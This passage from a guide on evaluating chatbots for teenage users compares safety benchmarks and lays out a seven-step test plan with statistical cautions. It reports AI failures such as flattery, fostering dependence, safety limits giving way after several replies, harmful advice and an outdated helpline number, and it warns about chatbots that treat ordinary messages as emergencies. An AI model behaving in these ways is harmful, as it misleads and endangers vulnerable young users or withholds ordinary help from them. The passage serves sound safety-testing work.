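| SAFE-Teen | Up to 20 exchanges | Limits that give way, and missed warning signs | Dependence over weeks, and a product's own safeguards |
| KORA | Three exchanges | Flattery, clinging and harmful advice early in a chat | A limit that gives way on the seventh reply |
| MinorBench | One question | Whether a system prompt makes a model refuse | Whether the refusal helped or hurt |
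| SproutBench | One prompt | Large differences in tone and safety between models | Anything that depends on earlier messages |

### A test plan for a small team

Two people, with some help from a clinician or school counsellor, could run a small version of SAFE-Teen on their own product.

1. Set up test accounts with a teenage birthday on the finished product, with its system prompt, classifier and memory switched on. Warn whoever handles the alerts.
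2. Write 20 scenarios with the clinician, and make at least five of them ordinary. Pair the chemistry student's "what's the point" with the same words from a student who has just done one dull problem, and for whom a crisis line would be a mistake. Without such pairs, a chatbot that treats everything as an emergency would get full marks.
3. Before running anything, write down what counts as a pass, a partial pass and a failure. Useful criteria include asking about a hint, suggesting a particular person, not diagnosing, not claiming love and giving the same answer to a repeated question.
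4. Run each scenario three times, with a teenager who accepts help, one who declines it and one who keeps pushing back. Continue for at least ten exchanges. This gives 60 conversations, which a person can type or a language model can generate.
5. Have both people grade every conversation separately before comparing notes. At ten minutes each, 60 conversations take ten hours. If the team later uses a judge model, these grades can show which criteria it gets wrong.
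6. Check every helpline the chatbot mentions against the helpline's own website. KORA's testers found Meta AI giving a teenager with anorexia a number that had been out of service since 2023.
7. Change one thing at a time, such as a line of the system prompt, and run the same 60 conversations again.

Results from a small number of conversations can mislead. If 12 conversations went from fail to pass after a change and 4 went from pass to fail, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time, even if every conversation were independent. The team should repeat the run before relying on the improvement. If none of the 60 conversations fails, the true failure rate in similar conversations could still be about 5%.

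Ready-made tests can widen coverage. Herlin, in *How Product Builders are Using KORA to Make Their Apps Safer*, says connecting an app to KORA should take less than an hour, though the results may leave out filters and alerts outside the model. apgard ai's *Introducing the apgard Benchmark for Youth Mental Wellbeing* describes a free set of scenarios, built on KORA's software, that goes further into topics such as hiding self-harm or restrictive eating. A service that younger children might use should run separate tests for that age group, since *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) reports safety scores up to 11.5% lower with the youngest simulated children than with adolescents.

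The team should run the whole set again whenever its supplier updates the model, even if the update is supposed to be an improvement. On KORA, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 both scored lower than GPT-5.2.
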